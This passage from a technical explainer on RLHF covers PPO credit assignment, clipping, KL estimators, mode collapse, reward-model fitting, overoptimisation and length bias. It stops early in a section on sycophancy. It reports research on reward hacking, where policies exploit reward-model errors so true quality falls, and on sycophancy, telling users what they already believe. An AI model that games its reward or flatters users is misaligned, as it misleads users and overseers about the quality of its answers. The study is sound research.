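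PPO then estimates an advantage for each token from the predictions V_t of the critic, or value network, which is usually another copy of the language model. Lambert notes that the critic's training targets are rewards with the KL penalty already subtracted. The training code takes several gradient steps on the batch, then discards the answers and samples new ones from the updated model. Ziegler and colleagues took four steps per batch. For the style tasks, they used two million answers, or about 2,000 batches and 8,000 updates.

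### Which tokens get the credit

The reward model doesn't indicate which tokens made an answer good or bad. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. PPO's usual solution, generalised advantage estimation, starts from the change in the predicted reward when a token appears:

δ_t = R_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If a token makes a good score look more likely, the prediction rises and δ_t is positive. The advantage estimate adds later changes with shrinking weights:

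Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

Suppose an answer has four tokens, the last of which is the end-of-sequence token. The reward model gives the answer a score of 1, β is 0.1 and γ is 1.

| Token | log (π_old / π_ref) | Reward R_t | Value predicted before the token | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
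| 3 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At λ = 0, the second token gets most of the credit, because the predicted value rises from 0.50 to 0.90 when it appears. At λ = 1, each advantage is the reward that followed minus the predicted value, so the first token also gets credit for the second token's contribution. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes λ as a trade-off between bias and variance. A low λ makes the estimate depend more on a value network that may be wrong, while a high λ makes it vary more with the tokens sampled later.

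Subtracting the predicted reward reduces noise without changing the average update. The average stays the same because, when every sample has the same weight, the sampled tokens' pushes on the token scores average to zero over the policy's own samples. Without the subtraction, an answer with a reward of 5 would get an upward push even if the model usually gets 6, and only the larger pushes for better answers would eventually offset it.

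In a long answer, the final reward can have little influence on early tokens. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) argues that, with a single reward at the end, the guidance for early tokens mainly reflects future KL penalties, not the reward that training is meant to raise. The argument is strongest when the discount factor γ is below 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away counts for 0.6% of its value. Ziegler and colleagues set γ to 1, which Lambert describes as usual in RLHF, so the final score isn't discounted even for the first token. The value network still has to learn which early tokens lead to a high score.

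GRPO and RLOO avoid this estimation problem by giving every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct proof includes a needless detour, the detour gets as much credit as the decisive step. Over many answers, such detours get less credit on average than decisive steps because they also appear in incorrect proofs.

### The probability ratio and the clip

After the first gradient step on a batch, the model is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

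ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

which starts at 1 for every token. If the current model gives a token twice its old probability, the token counts twice, as it would appear about twice as often in fresh samples from the same context.

Maximising ρ_t Â_t alone can run away. Its gradient is ρ_t Â_t times the gradient of the token's log-probability, so a token that has already gained probability gets an even stronger push at the next step. PPO therefore maximises the average of

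min(ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t)

where the clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it. Once the probability passes 0.12, the clipped term is the smaller one, and it is flat, so the token contributes no further gradient. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing below 0.08.

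Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. For example, updates for other tokens might have lowered a good token's probability from 0.10 to 0.07. The unclipped term is then smaller, so the gradient remains and can raise the probability again. Clipping the ratio without taking the minimum would leave such mistakes uncorrected.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, because its policy for one of the robots ended up far worse than random. The version with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and versions with a penalty on the KL divergence between successive policies averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units,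 so these results are little guide to the right settings for a language model, but they show why reusing samples requires some limit on how far the policy changes.

Clipping limits how much the model changes on each batch, while the KL penalty penalizes its total distance from the reference model. A token whose probability grew by 20% in every batch would go from 0.1% to 50% in about 35 batches without crossing the clipping threshold. A large step can also overshoot the threshold, and updates for one token can push others past it because they share parameters. If the code makes only one gradient step per batch, clipping has no effect, since the ratio of new to old probability is still 1 for every token when the code computes the gradient.

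### The same push with a different weight

At the first step on a batch, PPO's push on the scores for a sampled token is

Â × (1 − π_i) for the sampled token, and −Â × π_i for every other token.

Apart from the factor Â, this is the maximum-likelihood push described earlier, so a PPO step on a token with an advantage of 1 is the same as a likelihood step that treats the token as training text. But PPO trains on tokens written by the model instead of by people, and the weight on each token can be large, small or negative, whereas in pretraining it is always 1.

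The four-answer example shows the effect on a whole distribution. It treats each answer as a single choice with its own score and omits the KL penalty. The average reward is 0.45, so A, with a reward of 0, has an advantage of −0.45. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the update changes each answer's score by its probability times its advantage, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proves for softmax policies. The last column gives the likelihood update from one demonstration of D.

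| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Average policy-gradient change | Likelihood change from one D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.27 | −0.60 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.55 | +0.14 | −0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.55 | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 | 1.55 | +0.08 | +0.95 |

B gains the most under the policy gradient, although D is twice as good, because D turns up only once in twenty samples. When D is sampled, it gets a strong push of 1.55 × 0.95, or 1.47. The demonstration raises D by 0.95 at once and lowers both A and B, because the likelihood loss contains no information that B is better than A. If the demonstrator had written A, the same loss would have raised A instead.

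An answer that doesn't appear in a batch gets no direct signal. A batch of 16 samples misses D 44% of the time. D's score then changes only through the updates for sampled answers, which affect every score because the probabilities must sum to 1. For example, a sampled A with an advantage of −0.45 pushes A's score down by 0.18 and pushes B's up by 0.11, C's by 0.05 and D's by 0.02. Penalizing A therefore raises the other answers' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, whether those answers are good or not.

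This limit is severe for real text. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens, and Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million. An excellent answer with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly not appear among them, though a demonstration could supply it directly. PPO can still reach such an answer if it shares features with answers that do appear, such as a polite opening or a habit of checking arithmetic, because making those features more likely also makes the answers that share them more likely. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless list sparse rewards and inefficient exploration of the word space among the reasons PPO is so sensitive to its settings for language models.

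PPO can also directly lower the probability of particular mistakes. If the model often invents a reference and the reward model gives it a low score, the tokens in that reference get negative advantages. SFT lowers their probability only indirectly, by raising the probability of what the demonstrator wrote in the same context, and demonstrators seldom reach the contexts where the model makes its typical errors. Under PPO, the model trains on contexts it generated itself. If it has already written a wrong intermediate result, it may sample a correction, earn a better score and learn to correct itself. Contexts that the policy no longer reaches get no direct updates unless developers mix in other text, and this affects how much the model forgets.

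### How common answers pull ahead

B and C have the same reward, so the target distribution keeps B 2.5 times as probable as C at any β. The update increases that ratio because it raises B's score by 0.14 and C's by 0.06. After eight exact updates without a penalty, each adding the average change to the scores, B is four times as probable as C. The ratio falls later, once D has raised the average reward above 1 and B's advantage has turned negative.

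*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* calls this a rich-get-richer loop and concludes that collapse is inevitable. The loop is real, but the proof doesn't support so broad a conclusion. If all answers have the same reward, every advantage is zero and their probabilities don't drift, although the paper says that equal rewards don't prevent collapse. The probabilities of equally good answers drift apart only when there are worse answers to keep their advantages positive. The paper also says that the result holds under any KL regularisation, but its proof uses only the gradient of expected reward. A KL penalty adds a pull back toward an answer's reference probability, which strengthens as the answer moves away from it.

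Solving the paper's equation for a right-or-wrong reward shows how far the drift can go. Suppose two correct answers start at 40% and 20%, and a single wrong answer has the other 40%. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, the first correct answer is about 8 times as probable as the second. At 99.9%, it is about 23 times as probable. The drift slows as the wrong answer disappears, because the advantages shrink too, so the growth is not steadily exponential as the paper describes. But the model can still come to strongly favor one correct answer as it nears perfect accuracy, even though both earn the same reward and there is no sampling noise. A penalty with a small β would be too weak to restore the original ratio quickly.

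The paper's experiments used GRPO, not PPO. In one grid test, two destinations had the same reward, but 35 paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. The model trained with GRPO found both early in training but ended up going to the first almost every time, despite an entropy bonus. Something similar may happen in a language model when one correct answer has many more phrasings than another. In a second test, Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, had to propose hypotheses consistent with given observations. After GRPO training, it recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, and dividing rewards by the frequency of each outcome raised this to 44%. For logical expressions, the same correction raised recovery from 9.5% to 61%. According to the paper, the correction does not carry over directly to PPO with a learned critic.

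Turner and Einhorn make an earlier argument about PPO in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The value estimate starts at 0 and is set to the latest reward after each episode. The first "wedding" therefore has an advantage of 1. A "party" then has an advantage of −0.5 and lowers the estimate to 0.5, so the next "wedding" has a positive advantage again, of 0.5. After four episodes the probability of "wedding" has risen from 50% to 88%, and it approaches 100% as the updates continue.

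One proposal is to compare each reward with a prediction for the particular word chosen, not with the model's average. Once the prediction is accurate, that word stops producing updates. In the example, this leaves "wedding" at about 62%. Training in effect adds each word's reward to its initial score, which gives the same result as the penalised target with β = 1.

A commenter objected that the oscillation comes from the way the example estimates values, and that the definition of advantage is sound. This is partly right, because the oscillating estimate speeds up the concentration, but maximising expected reward without a penalty would cause the concentration anyway.

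Einhorn tested both methods on a three-layer transformer that chose between "cooperate" and "defect" against its own previous move. PPO immediately learned the best strategy, alternating between the two. The modified version kept mixed strategies, but its results varied between trials, and it may have been drifting towards random play. Attempts to compare the methods on pretrained language models failed because the models did not learn the text games. Turner added in a footnote that, because of later evidence, he thought RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed when he wrote the argument.

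### Entropy and the clipping threshold

Researchers often track how a policy narrows by measuring its per-token entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a loop in which training reinforces successes, the distribution narrows, the model explores less and finds fewer new successes, and the next updates reinforce an even smaller set. Raising the probability of successful outputs lowers entropy only when those outputs were already likely, although the paper says it does so by definition.

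For a policy with a separate score for each option, a small update changes entropy by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π_i, Δz_i)

where Δz_i is the change in option i's score and the covariance is taken under the policy. Entropy falls when likely options gain and rises when unlikely ones do. The first update in the four-answer example raises entropy from 1.03 to 1.13 nats, because the likeliest answer is the worst. If A and B swapped starting probabilities, the first update would lower entropy from 1.03 to 0.98.

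Experiments on reasoning models fit this pattern. *PEAR* (2025) credits Cui and colleagues (2025) with showing that updates to tokens with both high probability and high advantage systematically reduce entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy loss mainly to tokens with positive advantages. *UloRL* (2025) narrows the cause to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. In its experiments on three models, entropy fell steadily during ordinary training and rose when the update excluded those tokens. A trained reasoning model is usually right more than half the time on tokens it predicts confidently, so high probability and high reward coincide much more than in the four-answer example. All these studies used verifiable rewards. With a learned reward model, the same covariance determines whether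 entropy rises or falls, but its sign depends on whether the reward model gives higher scores to what the policy already tends to write.

The clipping threshold can add to the narrowing because it is proportional to the token's probability before the update. At ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% loses its upward gradient at 1.2%, while a token at 50% can rise to 60%. A token above 83% can never reach its upper threshold, because a probability cannot exceed 1. DAPO, a modification of GRPO, raises the upper threshold to give rare tokens more room. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that PPO's clipping bounds the change in entropy and that DAPO's version implicitly helps to preserve it. Even with a bound on each change, the total loss of entropy can be large over thousands of updates. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy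 Flow Optimization* (2026) also compares entropy under GRPO with and without the higher threshold, and aims to correct an imbalance between tokens that raise entropy and tokens that lower it.

These findings show that the optimiser is one source of narrowing, because changing the threshold does not change the reward or the target. Most of the evidence comes from GRPO and related methods. PPO shares their clipped objective but uses a critic to assign advantages, so the effect may be larger or smaller.

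### Estimating the KL penalty

No one can compute the exact KL divergence between two language models over all possible answers, so training code estimates it from the sampled ones. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied the two most common estimators. With u = π_ref / π for a sampled token, they are

K1 = −log u  and  K3 = u − 1 − log u

Both estimators have the right average for samples from the current policy. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, so many developers prefer it. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and that gradient can be wrong even when the estimator's average is right.

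The result depends on whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, as PPO traditionally does, or adds it to the loss and differentiates it, as GRPO does.

| Estimator and place | Gradient of the intended penalty? | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No, it averages to zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
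| K3 in the loss | No, it follows forward KL at each token | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but does not, on average, pull the model towards the reference model, whatever the value of β. Putting K3 in the reward can push a token's probability further from its reference value. For example, when a token's probability has fallen from 0.30 under the reference model to 0.02, K1 is −2.7. In the reward, this acts as a bonus and pushes the probability back up, whereas K3 is 11.3, which acts as a large penalty and pushes the probability down further.

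Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using RLOO with verifiable rewards. K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss on every evaluation they report. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. They did not test PPO, but PPO traditionally uses K1 in the reward, the arrangement that performed best. Its gradient is unbiased only for fresh samples. From the second gradient step on a batch, the policy differs from the one that generated the answers, so all four arrangements have biased gradients.

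This complicates comparisons between algorithms. A GRPO run with K3 in its loss does not optimise J, even if it uses the same reward and β as a PPO run, so a difference between the trained models may come from the penalty rather than the critic.

### Why a run that stops early misses its target

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the gradient of the KL penalty is zero. The first update is therefore the same on average for every β, even though the target policy depends strongly on β. The value of β affects the updates only as the policy moves away from the reference model.

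The four-answer example at β = 0.2 shows how long the difference can take to appear. Each step adds the exact gradient of the penalised objective to the scores, without sampling noise or clipping.

| Point in training | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After 8 steps | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| After 15 steps | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Target | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

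If training stopped after eight steps, the model would mostly give B, which has a probability of 3% in the target distribution. Its answers would also be much more varied than the target, with an entropy of 1.20 nats against 0.21. In the example with two correct answers, the error goes the other way, and training makes the policy more one-sided than a penalised target would be. So we can't infer the optimum of the objective from a trained model's variety or its most common answer.

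Ziegler and colleagues saw signs of this when runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference model. The target depends only on the reward, β and the reference model, so runs that shared all three would have ended at the same divergence if they had reached it. For some experiments, they therefore chose a divergence in advance and adjusted β by up to 2% per batch, raising it when the policy had moved too far and lowering it when the policy had not moved far enough. This makes runs easier to compare, but it also shifts the target throughout training.

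## What the reward model passes on and what it distorts

The policy learns about human judgement only through the reward model's scores. What it learns therefore depends on how accurately those scores reflect the annotators' choices, and on what happens when training pushes the scores as high as it can.

### How developers fit a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with an added output layer that gives a single number. To fit it to annotators' comparisons, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns two scores into a predicted preference:

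P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

For a gap of 0, the formula predicts an even split. For a gap of 1, it predicts that 73% of annotators will choose the first answer, and for a gap of 2, 88%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents the formula as a case of a random utility model, in which each answer has an underlying value, annotators perceive that value with random noise, and they pick whichever answer seems better. The σ above results when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped.

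The loss on one comparison, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This is the log loss of pretraining, applied to a two-way choice. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) splits it, like the pretraining loss, into a KL divergence from the human label to the predicted preference and an entropy term that the model cannot change. The updates also match those of pretraining. If the reward model gave the answer the annotator chose a 70% chance of winning, that answer's score gets an upward push of 0.30 and the other's gets an equal downward push. Over many judgements of the same pair, the pushes cancel when the predicted probability of each answer winning equals the share of annotators who chose it.

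RLHF still includes a maximum-likelihood step, but that step fits the reward model to judgements about text rather than to the text itself. At its optimum, the reward model gives calibrated predictions of which responses annotators would prefer, even when their judgement is poor.

The reward model's loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes neither the loss nor the target distribution, so an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. Within a prompt, the size of a gap is meaningful because the formula measures it in log-odds. The exception is when everyone prefers y₁. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so the fitted gap depends on how long training runs and on what the model has learned from other comparisons.

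### From a majority to near-unanimity

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer X to answer Y. The best-fitting reward gap is log(0.6 / 0.4) = log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the target distribution favours X by a ratio of 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the ratio is 1.5 to 1, matching the annotators' split. At β = 0.1 it is about 58 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this exponent for two answers and points out that RLHF can raise a population's preferences to the 10th or even the 100th power.

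| Annotators who prefer X | Fitted gap | Target share of X at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The reward model in this example still encodes the disagreement, since the gap still gives the 60%. The policy loses it when training optimises the score with a small β.

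The score discards the reason for the disagreement. The gap is log 1.5 whether six people in ten always want X and the other four always want Y, or every person chooses X six times in ten. A policy that almost always gives X would regularly disappoint four people in ten in the first population and hardly anyone in the second.

With three or more answers, the fit can also lose information. For example, three equally large groups of annotators might rank the answers, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives every answer the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If they compare only X with Y and Y with Z, the fit puts X above Z by log 4 and predicts that 80% of people prefer X to Z,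 although two thirds actually prefer Z to X. At β = 0.1, the target would then favour X over Z by about a million to one.

So the choice of which pairs to compare can affect the result as much as the votes do. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a general version of this. It defines distortion as how far the average benefit to users can fall below the best achievable, and shows that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit when the two answers in a pair are sampled in a correlated way.

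### Preference collapse and a proposed correction

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that RLHF would misrepresent preferences even with a perfect reward model. With a 51% to 49% split, unpenalised training would give the majority's answer every time. The KL penalty avoids that outcome but brings in the reference model's own leanings. For two answers at β = 1, the target share of X is

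p_ref(X) · p_pref(X) / [p_ref(X) · p_pref(X) + p_ref(Y) · p_pref(Y)]

where p_ref is the reference model's split between the two answers and p_pref is the annotators' split. If 60% of annotators prefer X but the reference model gives Y nine times out of ten, the target gives X only 14% of the time. When the reference model's split is close to 0 or 1, the annotators' opinions hardly matter, and Xiao and colleagues call this extreme preference collapse.

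They then looked for it in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared how the reference model and the reward model split probability between the two. The reference model's splits were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's covered the whole range.

Their correction, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), whose average is the policy's entropy. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)), so a 60% preference for one response over another becomes a 60–40 split in their probabilities, regardless of the reference model. On real text this failed at first, producing samples that did not read like natural language. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity (roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step) of about 2,344 under preference matching, compared with about 7 under ordinary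 RLHF.

Suppose each output's probability is proportional to e raised to its reward, one good answer has a reward of 5, and a million strings of nonsense each have a reward of −5. The good answer's weight is e⁵, or about 148, but the nonsense has a combined weight of about 6,700 and gets 98% of the probability. In ordinary RLHF, the reference model prevents this by giving nonsense almost no probability to begin with.

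Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the KL penalty for text that the reference model finds unlikely and used the entropy bonus only above a probability threshold. They trained both versions with PPO on a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then measured the KL divergence between how the trained model and the reward model split probability between paired answers. With the best settings they highlight, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This closer agreement with the reward model did not make the output more varied. The corrected models had lower output entropy than ordinary RLHF in every setting they report, for example 0.79 against 1.05 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and a threshold of 0.3.

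The central claim, that a perfect reward model does not make the target match human preferences, is correct. Blaming the reference model is less convincing. Two complete answers differ in dozens of tokens, so one is usually far more probable than the other even if both express the same view. Xiao and colleagues themselves suspect that differences in length produce many of the extreme splits. An opinion's share of a model's output is its total probability across all phrasings, which comparing two particular texts does not measure.

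*Beyond RLHF* (2025) derives a similar entropy term from a different assumption, that annotators' choices reflect the probabilities of an ideal language model. Trying to recover that model leads to the RLHF objective plus the entropy term, which the paper describes as a correction. *Verbalized Sampling*, discussed below, accepts that the optimisation favours majorities but argues that the preference data already contain a bias of their own.

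### Copying an error and searching for one

Maximum likelihood matches the frequencies in its data, so if 2% of the demonstrations contain an invented reference, an ideal SFT model invents one 2% of the time. An imperfect fit can add other errors, but more data from the same source tends to remove them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures one such error, a mismatch between models and humans in the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had a median chance 1.6 to 2.9 times that of the survey respondents they were meant to imitate. Ordinary likelihood training on enough survey responses brought all four close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human solutions and others less, and fine-tuning moved both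 groups towards the human level.

Reward maximisation can make an error much more common. Suppose the reference model invents a citation in 2% of its answers, and the reward model, which cannot check citations, scores those answers 0.5 higher than the others because they look well supported. At β = 1, the target distribution raises their share to 3.3%. At β = 0.1, it multiplies their odds by e⁵, which raises their share to 75%. If the reward model had instead scored them 0.5 lower than the others, their share at β = 0.1 would have fallen to about 0.01%. A reward model's overestimates and underestimates may average out over the reference model's answers, but not over the trained policy's, because training moves probability towards the answers that the reward model overestimates.

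Suppose that, across the reference model's answers, true quality is normally distributed with variance s², and the reward model's error is independent of it and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance e². The target distribution then raises average quality by s²/β and average error by e²/β. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is error. Lowering β increases both gains by the same factor, so that share stays the same.

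Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches the same conclusion from economics. He models RLHF as an exponential reweighting of a distribution over quality, which raises welfare when the reward is well aligned and stable but can amplify a misspecified reward. More broadly, he advises training a predictor with a proper scoring rule and applying preferences afterwards, so that changing the objective does not require a new predictor. He allows an exception when working from raw probabilities would take users too much effort, as it would for most users of a chat assistant.

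### Measuring overoptimisation

The calculation with bell curves predicts disappointing gains but never a loss of quality. In real training, however, true quality can fall past some point while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge the policy at every stage of many training runs would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels and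 kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy alone and tracked both scores, treating the gold score as true quality.

They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged SFT model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model has an exact formula if no scores tie:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

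We can derive it by ranking the original model's answers by score on a scale u from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n samples, which equals the expression above. It grows slowly with n, from 0.64 nats for n = 4 to 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

With d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

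best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

PPO: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants that differ between the methods and depend on the size of the proxy; b is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance, or four times the KL at the peak. The PPO curve returns to the starting quality at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They warn that the PPO formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

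Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same comparisons four times did not, so the proxies needed more data, not more training steps.

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. KL is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised, because a policy can drift from its starting point in ways unrelated to reward, which still increases its KL. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores instead made the two methods look much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher gold peak.

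In these runs, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score. The penalty made training settle earlier and otherwise had an effect like stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their PPO settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all other experiments. The PPO curve therefore describes reward maximisation limited by the number of steps and PPO's clipping, without the KL penalty that most RLHF systems include in the objective.

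If the reward model's errors are independent and bell-shaped, true quality rises in proportion to d, as in the a·d term of the best-of-n formula, and a noisier reward model gives a shallower slope. This explains the rise in the curves but not the fall. Quality can drop as the score rises only if the errors have some other shape, for example if they are largest on unusual answers that the comparison data barely covered.

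Unlike human raters, a gold reward model has the same kind of architecture as the proxies and scores a given response the same way every time, so the proxies may have learned its preferences more easily than they would have learned human ones. The shape of the curves matters more than the exact coefficients.

### What later work confirmed and revised

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reexamined the effect of the amount of comparison data, for which the 2022 experiments had yielded no clean law. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies, built on Qwen3 models, have 0.6 to 4 billion. The study varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt.

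They also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model in which the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation s:

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

K is the KL allowed for the policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. When K is smaller than the logarithm, the gain can grow with √K, as in the earlier curves. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no information about which of the remaining answers are better. Developers should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of M. More data helps slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%.

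In the experiments, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for noiseless labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (0.990 against 0.992), so the data clearly rule out fast growth but only weakly favour the square-root form. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of sampled answers towards the ideal π*, and left human preferences and policy training to future work. Their law therefore describes the limit set by the information in the comparisons, which PPO may not reach.

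Overoptimisation can also occur without PPO or a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar declines at high KL in DPO and related methods, sometimes before training has gone through the preference data once. These methods still fit the policy to preferences through an implicit reward, so the policy can exploit errors in that reward.

The effect of policy size remains unsettled. Gao and colleagues tested policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold was about the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this with a later result for DPO-type methods, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion one. The review also cites evidence from other reinforcement-learning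 tasks that more capable agents often exploit a faulty reward more, earning a higher proxy reward but a lower true one.

### Length

A bias in a trained model can start with the annotators, the reward model's fit, or the optimisation. Length bias involves all three. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The fitted reward gap is 0.20, and at β = 0.1 the target favours the longer answer by more than 7 to 1. Annotators may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, which often contain more information, but a reward model can learn to reward length itself.

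In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues studied the role of answer length in PPO on three sets of preference data. They compared answers of similar length from before and after training to separate reward gains due to longer answers from other gains. Most of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the SFT model in evaluations. They tried to counter the bias at several stages and concluded that it came mainly from the reward models, which picked up length preferences in the data too readily.

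The preference-matching experiments show that the objective itself can also make answers longer. With the same preference data and kind of reward model, Llama-2-7B's answers averaged 108 to 131 tokens under ordinary RLHF and 246 to 256 under the corrected objective with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.3. This is probably because the entropy bonus adds up over tokens, so a longer answer gets more of it.

General-purpose models used as judges show a related weakness. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had models from successive training stages of two open families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, choose between pairs of short stories. Story length swayed the post-trained models more than the base models. The post-trained models had all gone through SFT, and most had also gone through DPO, but none had been trained against a separate reward model. Their greater bias must therefore come from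 those stages or the data used in them.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they already believe. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, traced it through training. They used GPT-4 to label features of each answer in about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, then fitted a regression to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors.

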